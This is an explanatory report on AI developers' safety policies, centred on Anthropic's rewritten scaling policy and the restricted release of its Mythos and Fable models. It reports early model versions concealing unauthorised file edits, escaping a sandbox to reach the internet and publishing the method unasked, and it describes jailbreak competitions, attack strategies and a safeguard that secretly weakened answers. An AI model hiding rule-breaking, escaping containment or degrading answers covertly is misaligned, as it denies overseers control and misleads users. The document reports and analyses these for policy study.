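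Some of the safeguards may also have been impossible to achieve. RAND says its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

GovAI compares three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused when the time came, but it believed it would then lose its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but that would have given it an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. The third option was to drop the promise and explain why. GovAI's authors disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

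This is a good argument against retaining a promise that the company would not honour, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have been willing to honour it. Making it easier to declare a dangerous capability by requiring less of the company afterwards also makes the declaration less useful. GovAI itself thinks Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals.

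### What depends on competitors

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which the behaviour of competitors changes what Anthropic must do.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Requiring a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
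| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Matching or exceeding these competitors' overall protection, as far as it can judge | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

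If Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models and one of the competitors is careless, neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not all of its competitors are safe. This situation worries Anthropic most, and with several companies close together in capability, it may also be the most likely.

"Highly capable" here refers only to models that pass Anthropic's threshold for automating or dramatically accelerating AI research. A model that could help design a new virus but fell short of that threshold would trigger neither commitment to delay, even if Anthropic were the only company that had such a model.

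Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations has arisen. Its commitments to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so the policy does not require it to wait when the evidence is unclear. Under the old policy, by contrast, uncertainty led Anthropic to apply the stricter protections to Opus 4 in May 2025. The appendix does add that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and version 3.1 explicitly says that the company remains free to do so.

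### Will rivals build it anyway?

The argument against one developer stopping alone starts with a prediction that other companies will develop the same capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and rarely more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If he is right, a developer that holds back a general ability such as skilled programming will delay its arrival only briefly.

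The argument that others will build it anyway doesn't account for when they will build it. If competitors are six months behind, a company that waits gives software makers and researchers up to six months to repair flaws and improve safeguards. A short delay may help much more when the defence consists mostly of fixing known flaws than when it requires years of preparation. A competitor might also develop the capability and restrict who can use it.

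When competitors will reach a capability also depends partly on the company making the prediction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A strong model shows rivals what is possible and attracts investment to the whole industry. So when Anthropic treats its rivals' progress as fixed, it leaves out its own influence on them. One reply is that with several companies at the frontier, the loss of one would slow the others only a little. Nobody seems to have measured how much, and the amount would differ between a company in first place and one in fourth.

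### Does stopping alone change anything?

If one company stops, its customers can go elsewhere and its competitors can catch up. Anthropic also made this point about joint pauses in a June 2026 statement that Quartz (2026) reported. It argued that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

A pause could also change what others do. GovAI thinks it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, because it would have been expensive, and that it might have prompted governments or other companies to act. A risk report that calls the danger unacceptable while the company keeps selling the model would not have the same effect. A contributor to *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly says that if only a global pause can help, the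 important question is whether Anthropic's stopping would make one more likely.

But such a pause would probably come when nobody could prove the danger. For months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic could not show whether the model's biological risk was low or high. If it had stopped selling models during that period, officials might have taken this for a false alarm and reacted more slowly to the next warning. A pause after an incident or a striking demonstration would therefore probably persuade more people than one that a policy triggered because a test was inconclusive.

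Anthropic's belief in a "race to the top" makes it harder to dismiss the signal a pause would send, because if competitors copy its other safety practices, they might copy a pause too. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Rivals would probably be less willing to copy a pause than a classifier, because they can add a classifier and keep their customers, but pausing would mean giving up the advantage they had just gained from Anthropic's pause. Amodei also says that a leading company's example carries more weight, so a long pause would gradually weaken the influence that was supposed to justify it.

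Companies can escape this problem together only if they trust each other's promises. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic, by going back on its commitments, made future coordination harder, both among AI companies and between companies and governments. On this view, the rewrite helped create the conditions that Anthropic cited to justify it.

### Would the least careful developer set the pace?

Anthropic predicts that if careful companies drop out, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do useful safety research. This argument rests on Amodei's view that the size of the danger depends on how people build AI, including which safeguards they use and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, and therefore on which companies lead.

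One objection in the LessWrong discussion is that Anthropic does not need to be in the lead if alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, is either fairly easy or extremely hard. If it is fairly easy once a smart enough AI can work on it, whichever company leads will solve it, since even a company with bad intentions wants to keep control of its own AI. If it is extremely hard, Anthropic will fail too, and it makes no difference which company fails first.

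That leaves out the cases in between, where a company that tries hard succeeds and a company in a hurry fails. A careful leader would do most of its good in those cases. The objection is also weaker for misuse. Every developer has a strong interest in keeping control of its own models, but a careless one has less reason to worry about customers using them to harm other people.

The claim about research has become weaker. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called for a joint slowdown, Amodei argued that pausing made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception. Today's models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. A company that stopped training larger models could still study its existing ones, at least until they were so far behind the frontier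 that they no longer resembled the models causing concern. It would also need money to pay its researchers, which is harder to get without new products.

A company is careful only as long as it acts carefully, and that includes how long it is willing to wait. If a careful developer speeds up to keep pace with a careless one, it becomes less careful, and there is less reason to want it in the lead. Anthropic's promise to keep at least its ASL-3 protections limits how far it can relax its precautions against biological weapons, but the limit is much less definite for the later thresholds.

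### Marginal risk in numbers

*Marginal risk* is the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' models would cause anyway. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems pose relatively less risk when one accounts for "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate what must be true for the argument to hold.

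Suppose a developer's model causes 1 unit of risk a year, where a unit could be a certain expected number of serious cyberattacks. The developer's rivals have weaker safeguards, so the same use would cause 1.5 units a year if it all took place on their models. The developer considers withdrawing its model.

If 80% of the use would move to rivals, it would cause 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 units there. Withdrawal removes 1 unit and creates 1.2, so total risk rises by 0.2. If only 50% would move, it would cause 0.75 units, and total risk falls by 0.25. In general, if a share $s$ of the use moves and rivals' models are $r$ times as risky, the change in risk is

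$$\Delta = s \times r - 1,$$

and withdrawal breaks even when $s = 1/r$, which here is 67%.

| Rivals' risk for the same use | Share that must move before withdrawal adds risk |
|---|---|
| 1 (equally safe) | Never adds risk |
| 1.25 | More than 80% |
| 1.5 | More than 67% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 3 | More than 33% |

So a developer can make this argument only if its model is safer than the ones its users would switch to. If rival models are just as safe, withdrawing its own cannot raise the total risk, even if every user switches.

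The share has to be of dangerous use, which could be quite different from the share of customers. Most office workers could switch chatbots in an afternoon, but a criminal who needs a skill that only one model has cannot switch until a rival catches up. The argument is therefore weakest when one model is well ahead in a dangerous ability, and much stronger when several companies already sell that ability.

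The result also depends on how rivals react. At 80%, withdrawal stops adding risk if it leads the rivals to cut their own risk from 1.5 to 1.25, a reduction of one sixth. This counts only the users who moved, but the improvement would also protect the rivals' existing users. The disagreement about whether a pause would influence anyone is important because a fairly small influence is enough to reverse the answer.

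Withdrawal is also rarely the only alternative to releasing the model as it stands, so showing that withdrawal would do harm doesn't show that the developer should release the model unchanged. Suppose the developer instead strengthens its safeguards and halves its risk, but the safeguards annoy 20% of its users into leaving for a rival. The remaining users cause 0.4 units and the ones who left cause 0.3, so the total falls from 1 unit to 0.7. In this example, that is better than withdrawing at either 80% or 50%.

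A developer that discounts the harm its model does because "others would do it anyway" has to discount the model's benefits for the same reason. If 80% of its users would find an equally useful model elsewhere, they would get most of the benefits without it. This discount doesn't apply to the developer's revenue, because when users leave, it loses all the money they were paying, even if they are no worse off.

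### When every developer reasons this way

Three developers could each believe that their own model causes 1 unit of risk and that the others' would cause 1.5. Each could then calculate that withdrawing would add 0.2 units and decide to stay. At most one of them can be right about being the safest. Each can easily believe it is the safest because it knows its own safeguards in detail and its competitors' mostly from the outside.

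The problem remains even if the estimates are perfectly accurate. Suppose the three models each carry 1 unit of risk, and 80% of a model's users would switch to the other two if it were withdrawn. A developer that withdraws alone cuts total risk by 0.2 units and loses all its revenue from the model, so it will probably stay. If all three withdrew together, they would remove all 3 units, fifteen times as much, even though each is correct that stopping alone would achieve little.

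The word "unavoidably" causes trouble because Anthropic and OpenAI each have to take the other's models as given. Each company counts the other's risk as part of the background and reports only the small amount it adds, and when all the additions are small, nobody seems to be responsible for the total. This is one reason to value Anthropic's promise that its risk reports will acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

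The usual remedy for such a problem is a rule that binds everyone. GovAI argues that Anthropic, by its own logic, should have pressed harder for regulation, whereas Karnofsky thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely. Anthropic later moved towards GovAI's position. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety.

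### Approval by the Board and the Trust

If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the risk report on their own. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it. The trustees are outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, which gave the Trust the power to elect some of its directors.

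If Anthropic concludes that AI systems such as its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by its marginal contribution to that risk, the report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. Anthropic must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

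In the example's terms, Anthropic would have to show its evidence for how risky its rivals are ($r$). The list does not require it to estimate the share of dangerous use that would move to them ($s$), although the argument fails without that estimate.

The rule lets people who do not run the company reject its most convenient argument, and Mowshowitz counts these veto points among the few soft commitments that matter most. But the policy contains no test for what counts as a "major role", and it leaves the interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision would otherwise be final. The approval applies to a report that appears every three to six months, and no clause expressly requires a launch between reports to wait for the next one. The board also need only consult the Trust before amending the policy, so it could remove the Trust's veto without the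 Trust's agreement.

GovAI suggests a simpler rule that would require the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. The company could then not avoid a vote by justifying its decision in some other way.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had its own clause about competitors since April 2025. If another leading developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the other company has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

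This is close to the exception in Anthropic's 2024 footnote. OpenAI starts from a high standard and may lower it after a particular event, whereas Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and may raise it. An advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that outsiders can notice when the company lowers its standard, because it has to announce that it is using the clause and name the area. Anthropic can fall short of its industry recommendations without such an announcement, although its risk reports are supposed to describe the gap.

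The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the careless developer also limits how far standards can fall. Suppose two companies follow OpenAI's clause, and a third releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. Both may relax their safeguards, but not to the third company's level, and neither can use the other's slightly weaker safeguards as an excuse to go lower still. Their standards could still end up just above those of the worst developer in the market. Google's framework allows similar reasoning when the company assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

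How much this would matter depends on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. In the earlier example, a developer at 1 unit could loosen its safeguards until it reached 1.4 and still be more protective than rivals at 1.5. If the people who cause harm have already moved to the rivals, loosening them adds almost no risk. If they have stayed because the developer's model is more capable, doing so could add as much as 0.4 units, and the condition should rule it out.

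### Slowing down without a promise

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, then slowed down twice within the year. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the first occasion, which became public around the start of September. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and gave safety work to researchers who normally train new models. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

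On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. WPXI reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident or concern had prompted it. Well over 100 people were moving to that work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, while smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also held back models it had already trained. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today describes a narrower pause, covering some models until Anthropic has better systems for detecting misuse.

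In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are compatible if the objection depends on the length of the delay. He considers six weeks substantial because competitors are often only a few months behind, but a company can lose six weeks and remain at the frontier. The old policy could have required a pause of any length, perhaps years if the missing safeguard was security against the most capable states. The argument against stopping alone is much stronger for an open-ended pause than for a six-week delay, and Anthropic's conduct suggests that it recognizes this.

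Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company went public. This is weak evidence of what a delay costs, because share prices move for many reasons and customers had not yet had time to leave. The policy did not require the delay, and Anthropic's management can end it when it chooses. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January.

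## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5: from restricted access to general release

The first model Anthropic assessed under its rewritten policy was Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to sell to the public. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and offered it to about 50 organisations for defensive work. Nine weeks later the company released a slightly stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards meant to block its hacking and biology skills.

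### Six weeks of internal use

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company did this because it suspected during training that the model would be unusually capable, and worried that it might damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February, the day Anthropic replaced its safety policy.

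A review that short can catch only behaviour that is fairly common. In fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, early versions broke a rule and then seemed to hide it. In one case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history. Testers would need about 300,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of behaviour that occurs once in 100,000, and they would also have to recognise it.

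Another early version was instructed to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and to message the researcher in charge. It gained internet access that the system was not supposed to allow and sent the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. It did not reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic reported no clear cases of concealment in the final version.

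Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models to date. People give a more capable model harder jobs and watch it less closely, so its rare failures can do more damage. Anthropic published its account of the review and the incidents on 7 April, six weeks after wide internal use began.

### What the hacking tests showed

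Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions. The model solved every challenge in all ten attempts, which mainly shows that the test had become too easy. CyberGym is a harder test in which the model receives a description of a known flaw in a real open-source project and has to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on the first try in 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

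The biggest change was in writing exploits, which are working code that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent. Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to find flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser that Mozilla then fixed in version 148. Opus 4.6 had turned those flaws into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made this task into a test, in which the model receives 50 groups of crashes, works out which are useful, and tries to write code that copies a secret from one directory to another.

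Anthropic left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so a success in this test would not have been enough to take over someone's computer. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, the model still did better than its predecessors. In total, it could use four flaws, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

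Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 compares Mythos Preview with two later models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 was already on general sale, and Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. The scores below are for the models without safeguards that block hacking.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: attempts that produced a full exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
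| ExploitBench: steps completed towards exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model, without hints, caused a memory crash | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced at the first try | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |

Opus 4.8 was only five points behind Mythos Preview at reproducing known flaws, but it produced a full Firefox exploit about one eighth as often. Models anyone could buy had been getting steadily better at finding flaws. The Mythos models stood out for how reliably they turned a flaw into an attack.

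Outside testers gave Mythos Preview simulated networks to attack. It was the first model to complete one from start to finish, and it carried out an attack on a simulated company, which would have taken an expert more than ten hours. The networks had weak security and no active defenders. The model failed on a simulated industrial system and could not find a new way out of a sandbox that was fully patched and properly configured.

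In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. But the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, the journalist Quinn reported. By June, some of the early limits no longer held, and the institute had seen Mythos Preview complete a test on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

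### A restriction that no rule required

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the April card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The policy has no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic judged that the risk from new biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it keeps for regulatory purposes, does cover hacking. Its lower tier is for models that give meaningful help with known attack techniques but still need people to complete large operations. Its upper tier is for models that can run whole operations alone and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic later put Mythos 5 in the lower tier, so Mythos Preview presumably belonged there too. The rating is surprisingly low for models that found unknown flaws and wrote exploits for them with little human steering, although writing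 an exploit is only one part of an operation.

The decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview was therefore a judgement by Anthropic's management. The model's cybersecurity skills help both people who fix software and people who attack it, and a general release would have given them to both groups at once. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounts that Anthropic also thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for the model. It planned to have future public models refuse most work on exploits.

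Anthropic was more careful than its policy required when it restricted access. Because the policy did not cover this decision, it had no rules for who had to approve the restriction or when it should end. Anthropic hoped to release models with similar abilities once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse, but it would decide for itself which safeguards met that standard.

The wording of the April card suggests what Anthropic thought it could control. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview's hacking skills could speed up attacks "if broadly available", so the harm depended on a decision the company was about to make. It wrote about stronger systems differently, expressing alarm that the world "looks on track" to build superhuman AI quickly without better safety mechanisms across the industry. This wording attributes the development to the world in general, although Anthropic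 is one of the few companies that could do it. The card mentions that Anthropic is working on its next generation of public models, but it discusses whether to release Mythos Preview at much greater length than whether to train something stronger.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. The launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations had access at first.

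Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing* added that $4 million went to open-source security groups.

Anthropic monitored three categories of activity for misuse. The first included writing computer worms, and Anthropic expected almost no legitimate use in this category. The second included developing exploits, which defenders sometimes need to do, and the third included looking for vulnerabilities, which they do routinely. Anthropic didn't block any of the three, because that would have stopped partners from doing the work it had recruited them for. It therefore relied mainly on choosing its partners carefully and monitoring them.

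Partners mostly scanned their own systems, so they could fix flaws before anyone else learned of them. For other organisations' software, Anthropic worked under disclosure programmes or similar arrangements. Whoever finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and withholds the details while the maker prepares a fix. The flaws the model found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video.

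By the start of June, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is about 200 per original partner. Anthropic then invited roughly 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries to join. OpenAI also has an access programme for defenders.

Finding a flaw protects users only once the maker has written a fix and they have installed it. A model can find flaws much faster than hospitals and small companies update their computers. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so users who have not installed it may be in more danger for a while. The figure of 10,000 is good evidence that partners used the model heavily, but weaker evidence of how much safer their users became.

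### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both have the same weights but different safeguards, so Anthropic could sell the model's ordinary skills, such as programming and office work, without giving every customer its hacking skills.

Fable 5 checks for hacking in two stages. A small detector, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a classifier, and the decision to block is based on both results. When a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for a weaker model to take over.

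The classifiers also cover most requests about biology and chemistry. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because the new model could do more real scientific work and well-funded groups might try to misuse it. Another classifier screens for *distillation*, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. Anthropic can lift each block separately, and planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology block but with the hacking block still in place.

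Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or software flaws, so a biologist or security engineer could expect far more interruptions. Anthropic knew the classifiers would catch many harmless requests and accepted this to release the model sooner.

On the ExploitBench tasks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the model usually had time to start a task but not finish it. When Fable 5 hands a request to Opus 4.8, the result is only as safe as Opus 4.8, which is much worse than Fable 5 at writing exploits but almost as good at reproducing known flaws.

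Anthropic also began keeping all traffic with these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people using the models through other companies' cloud services. Someone planning an attack may spread it over many innocent-looking requests, and staff can recognise the pattern only if they still have the earlier requests. Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looked at this data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. Anthropic's November product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes a planned alternative in which automated checks run on data that stays in the customer's own systems.

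### How well the safeguards held

Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get past the hacking safeguards. The public competition drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that worked on a single task. In a private competition, all 2,000 attempts on Fable 5 itself failed.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. The public competition used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. Anthropic estimated that the 100,000 attempts took about 1,000 hours, an average of about 36 seconds each, so most were probably quick tries. Participants could not automate their attacks properly, and after hitting a block they could not go back a step and try something else, as a real attacker could.

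Anthropic's own automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task. It could backtrack and break the task into harmless-looking pieces. It succeeded on 57% of tasks with Opus 4.8 and its normal safeguards, but on 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic did not consider the remaining 5% a serious weakness because some of the tasks were simple enough to have legitimate uses.

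Specialists did better. The UK institute's testers found a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about attacking software. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox, using a method that took five days to adapt to the final version. Another partner tried 30 public jailbreaks, none of which worked.

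A casual attacker who copies a trick from the internet will therefore probably fail, while an expert who spends a week on it may make some progress. Anthropic expected roughly this. It designed the classifiers to survive several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and planned to repair them quickly after any public universal jailbreak. This works well when people publicize their jailbreaks, but if an attacker keeps one secret, Anthropic has to detect the misuse itself. That is a stronger reason to keep the data than to be confident in the classifiers.

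### A safeguard that users could not see

A fourth kind of request was for help building the most advanced AI models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Anthropic had Fable 5 give less effective help with these requests instead of handing them over to Opus 4.8, and wrote in the original *System Card* that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

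The policy was public, but a user who received a weakened answer would not know it. A hidden limit is harder to get around, because someone who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until it works. But a researcher cannot tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, and may draw wrong conclusions about the model or their own work.

After strong criticism, Anthropic changed the safeguard within two days so that these requests visibly go to an Opus model, as other blocked requests do. Willison, a software developer, reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic told Wired it had made the wrong trade-off, and apologised. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the hidden version a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had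 legitimate reasons for limiting this kind of help.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it did not want to help other developers build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that critics suspected Anthropic also did not want to help its competitors. Either motive would lead to the same restriction. Anthropic's own researchers could still use the model to develop AI systems, so the rule slowed only other companies.

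### Off the market after three days

On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department banned Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The ban took effect immediately and, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone late that evening (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

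Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. RANE describes the method as a threat to national security that raised White House concern about Chinese access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

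If so, the method as demonstrated gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anyone with the report could check this marginal risk argument by running the same task on other models. The argument doesn't prove that the method would have failed on harder tasks, where Fable 5 is better than those models, though Anthropic thought the jailbreak was too narrow to work on such tasks.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because Anthropic knew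 who was using it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address the models' security risks, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test them and their safeguards before broad release.

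Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since begun work on a scale. Their draft rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much effort they need, and how easily others could find them. Anthropic says Amazon's method would have scored very low on how far it took an attacker beyond existing tools.

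### Was the danger overstated?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined all the public evidence its researchers could find and concluded that Mythos Preview's jump in writing exploits was real and large. It put the model about seven months ahead of the existing trend and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's ExploitBench results also show a gap, with Mythos Preview completing 69% of the steps and GPT-5.5 completing 34%. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe and that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, but models can look equal on easier tests because both are close to a perfect score.

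Epoch AI was less convinced that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. Glasswing partners reported a great many flaws, but they also spent far more on the search than anyone had before. With up to $100 million in credits, an older model might have found a large share of them. The small gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on CyberGym somewhat supports this.

In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to complaints that his explainer video had been too alarmist, and put the chance that the complaints were right at about 50%. Mowshowitz thought in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview fitted the existing trend given its larger size, but that models had become good enough at hacking to be frightening. Fox described a similar threshold effect in *5 Takes on Mythos*.

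Moderate progress on the individual steps of an attack can produce a large jump in complete exploits, because every step has to work. Suppose an exploit needs five steps. A model that completes each step 80% of the time will finish the whole exploit in about 33% of attempts, while a newer model that completes each step 95% of the time will finish it in about 77%. The success rate for complete exploits matters more than the rate for individual steps when deciding about a release.

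The calm after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence either way, because that model was worse at writing exploits and criminals may need months to build a new tool into their operations.

### Secrecy and marketing

A company that describes its product as too powerful to sell gets a lot of attention. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it was unclear how much people had helped it find the flaws. The restriction also had commercial advantages, because the credits introduced some of the world's largest companies to a model that cost more than twice as much as Fable 5 later did.

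Anthropic may have welcomed the publicity, but that has no bearing on whether the exploits worked. Outside tests are much better evidence of that than guesses about the company's motives. The UK institute tested the model independently and confirmed a substantial improvement. METR and Epoch AI also tested it before the announcement. Anthropic published the model's failures along with its successes, including embarrassing incidents from internal use, and for nine weeks it gave up the revenue it could have earned by selling its best model to everyone.

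The complaint about access was most justified in April, when the public had to rely on a few testers and on partners who received free credits. Since June, customers have been able to test most of Fable 5's abilities themselves, but not the hacking skills that started the argument.

### Who got protection first

Anthropic's choice of partners also determined whose systems the model would help secure first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, describes access as limited to a few major technology companies. JPMorganChase was a launch partner. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that German banks, meanwhile, were consulting the authorities and security experts about the risks.

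Anthropic replies that its partners maintain software that billions of people use. This is convincing for shared software, because when Microsoft fixes Windows or the Linux Foundation's developers fix Linux, everyone who installs the update benefits, including the German banks. The argument is much less convincing for a partner's private systems. If JPMorganChase fixes a mistake in its own payment software, that doesn't help a bank in Frankfurt with a different mistake in different software.

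Starting with shared software was therefore a sensible way to protect many people through a few organisations. However, nobody outside Anthropic had a formal say in which organisations were on the list, and the next 150 had to wait until June. A government might have ranked hospitals or power companies higher, but it would have needed time to draw up its own list, and in April no public body had a model like this to distribute.

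### What nine weeks achieved

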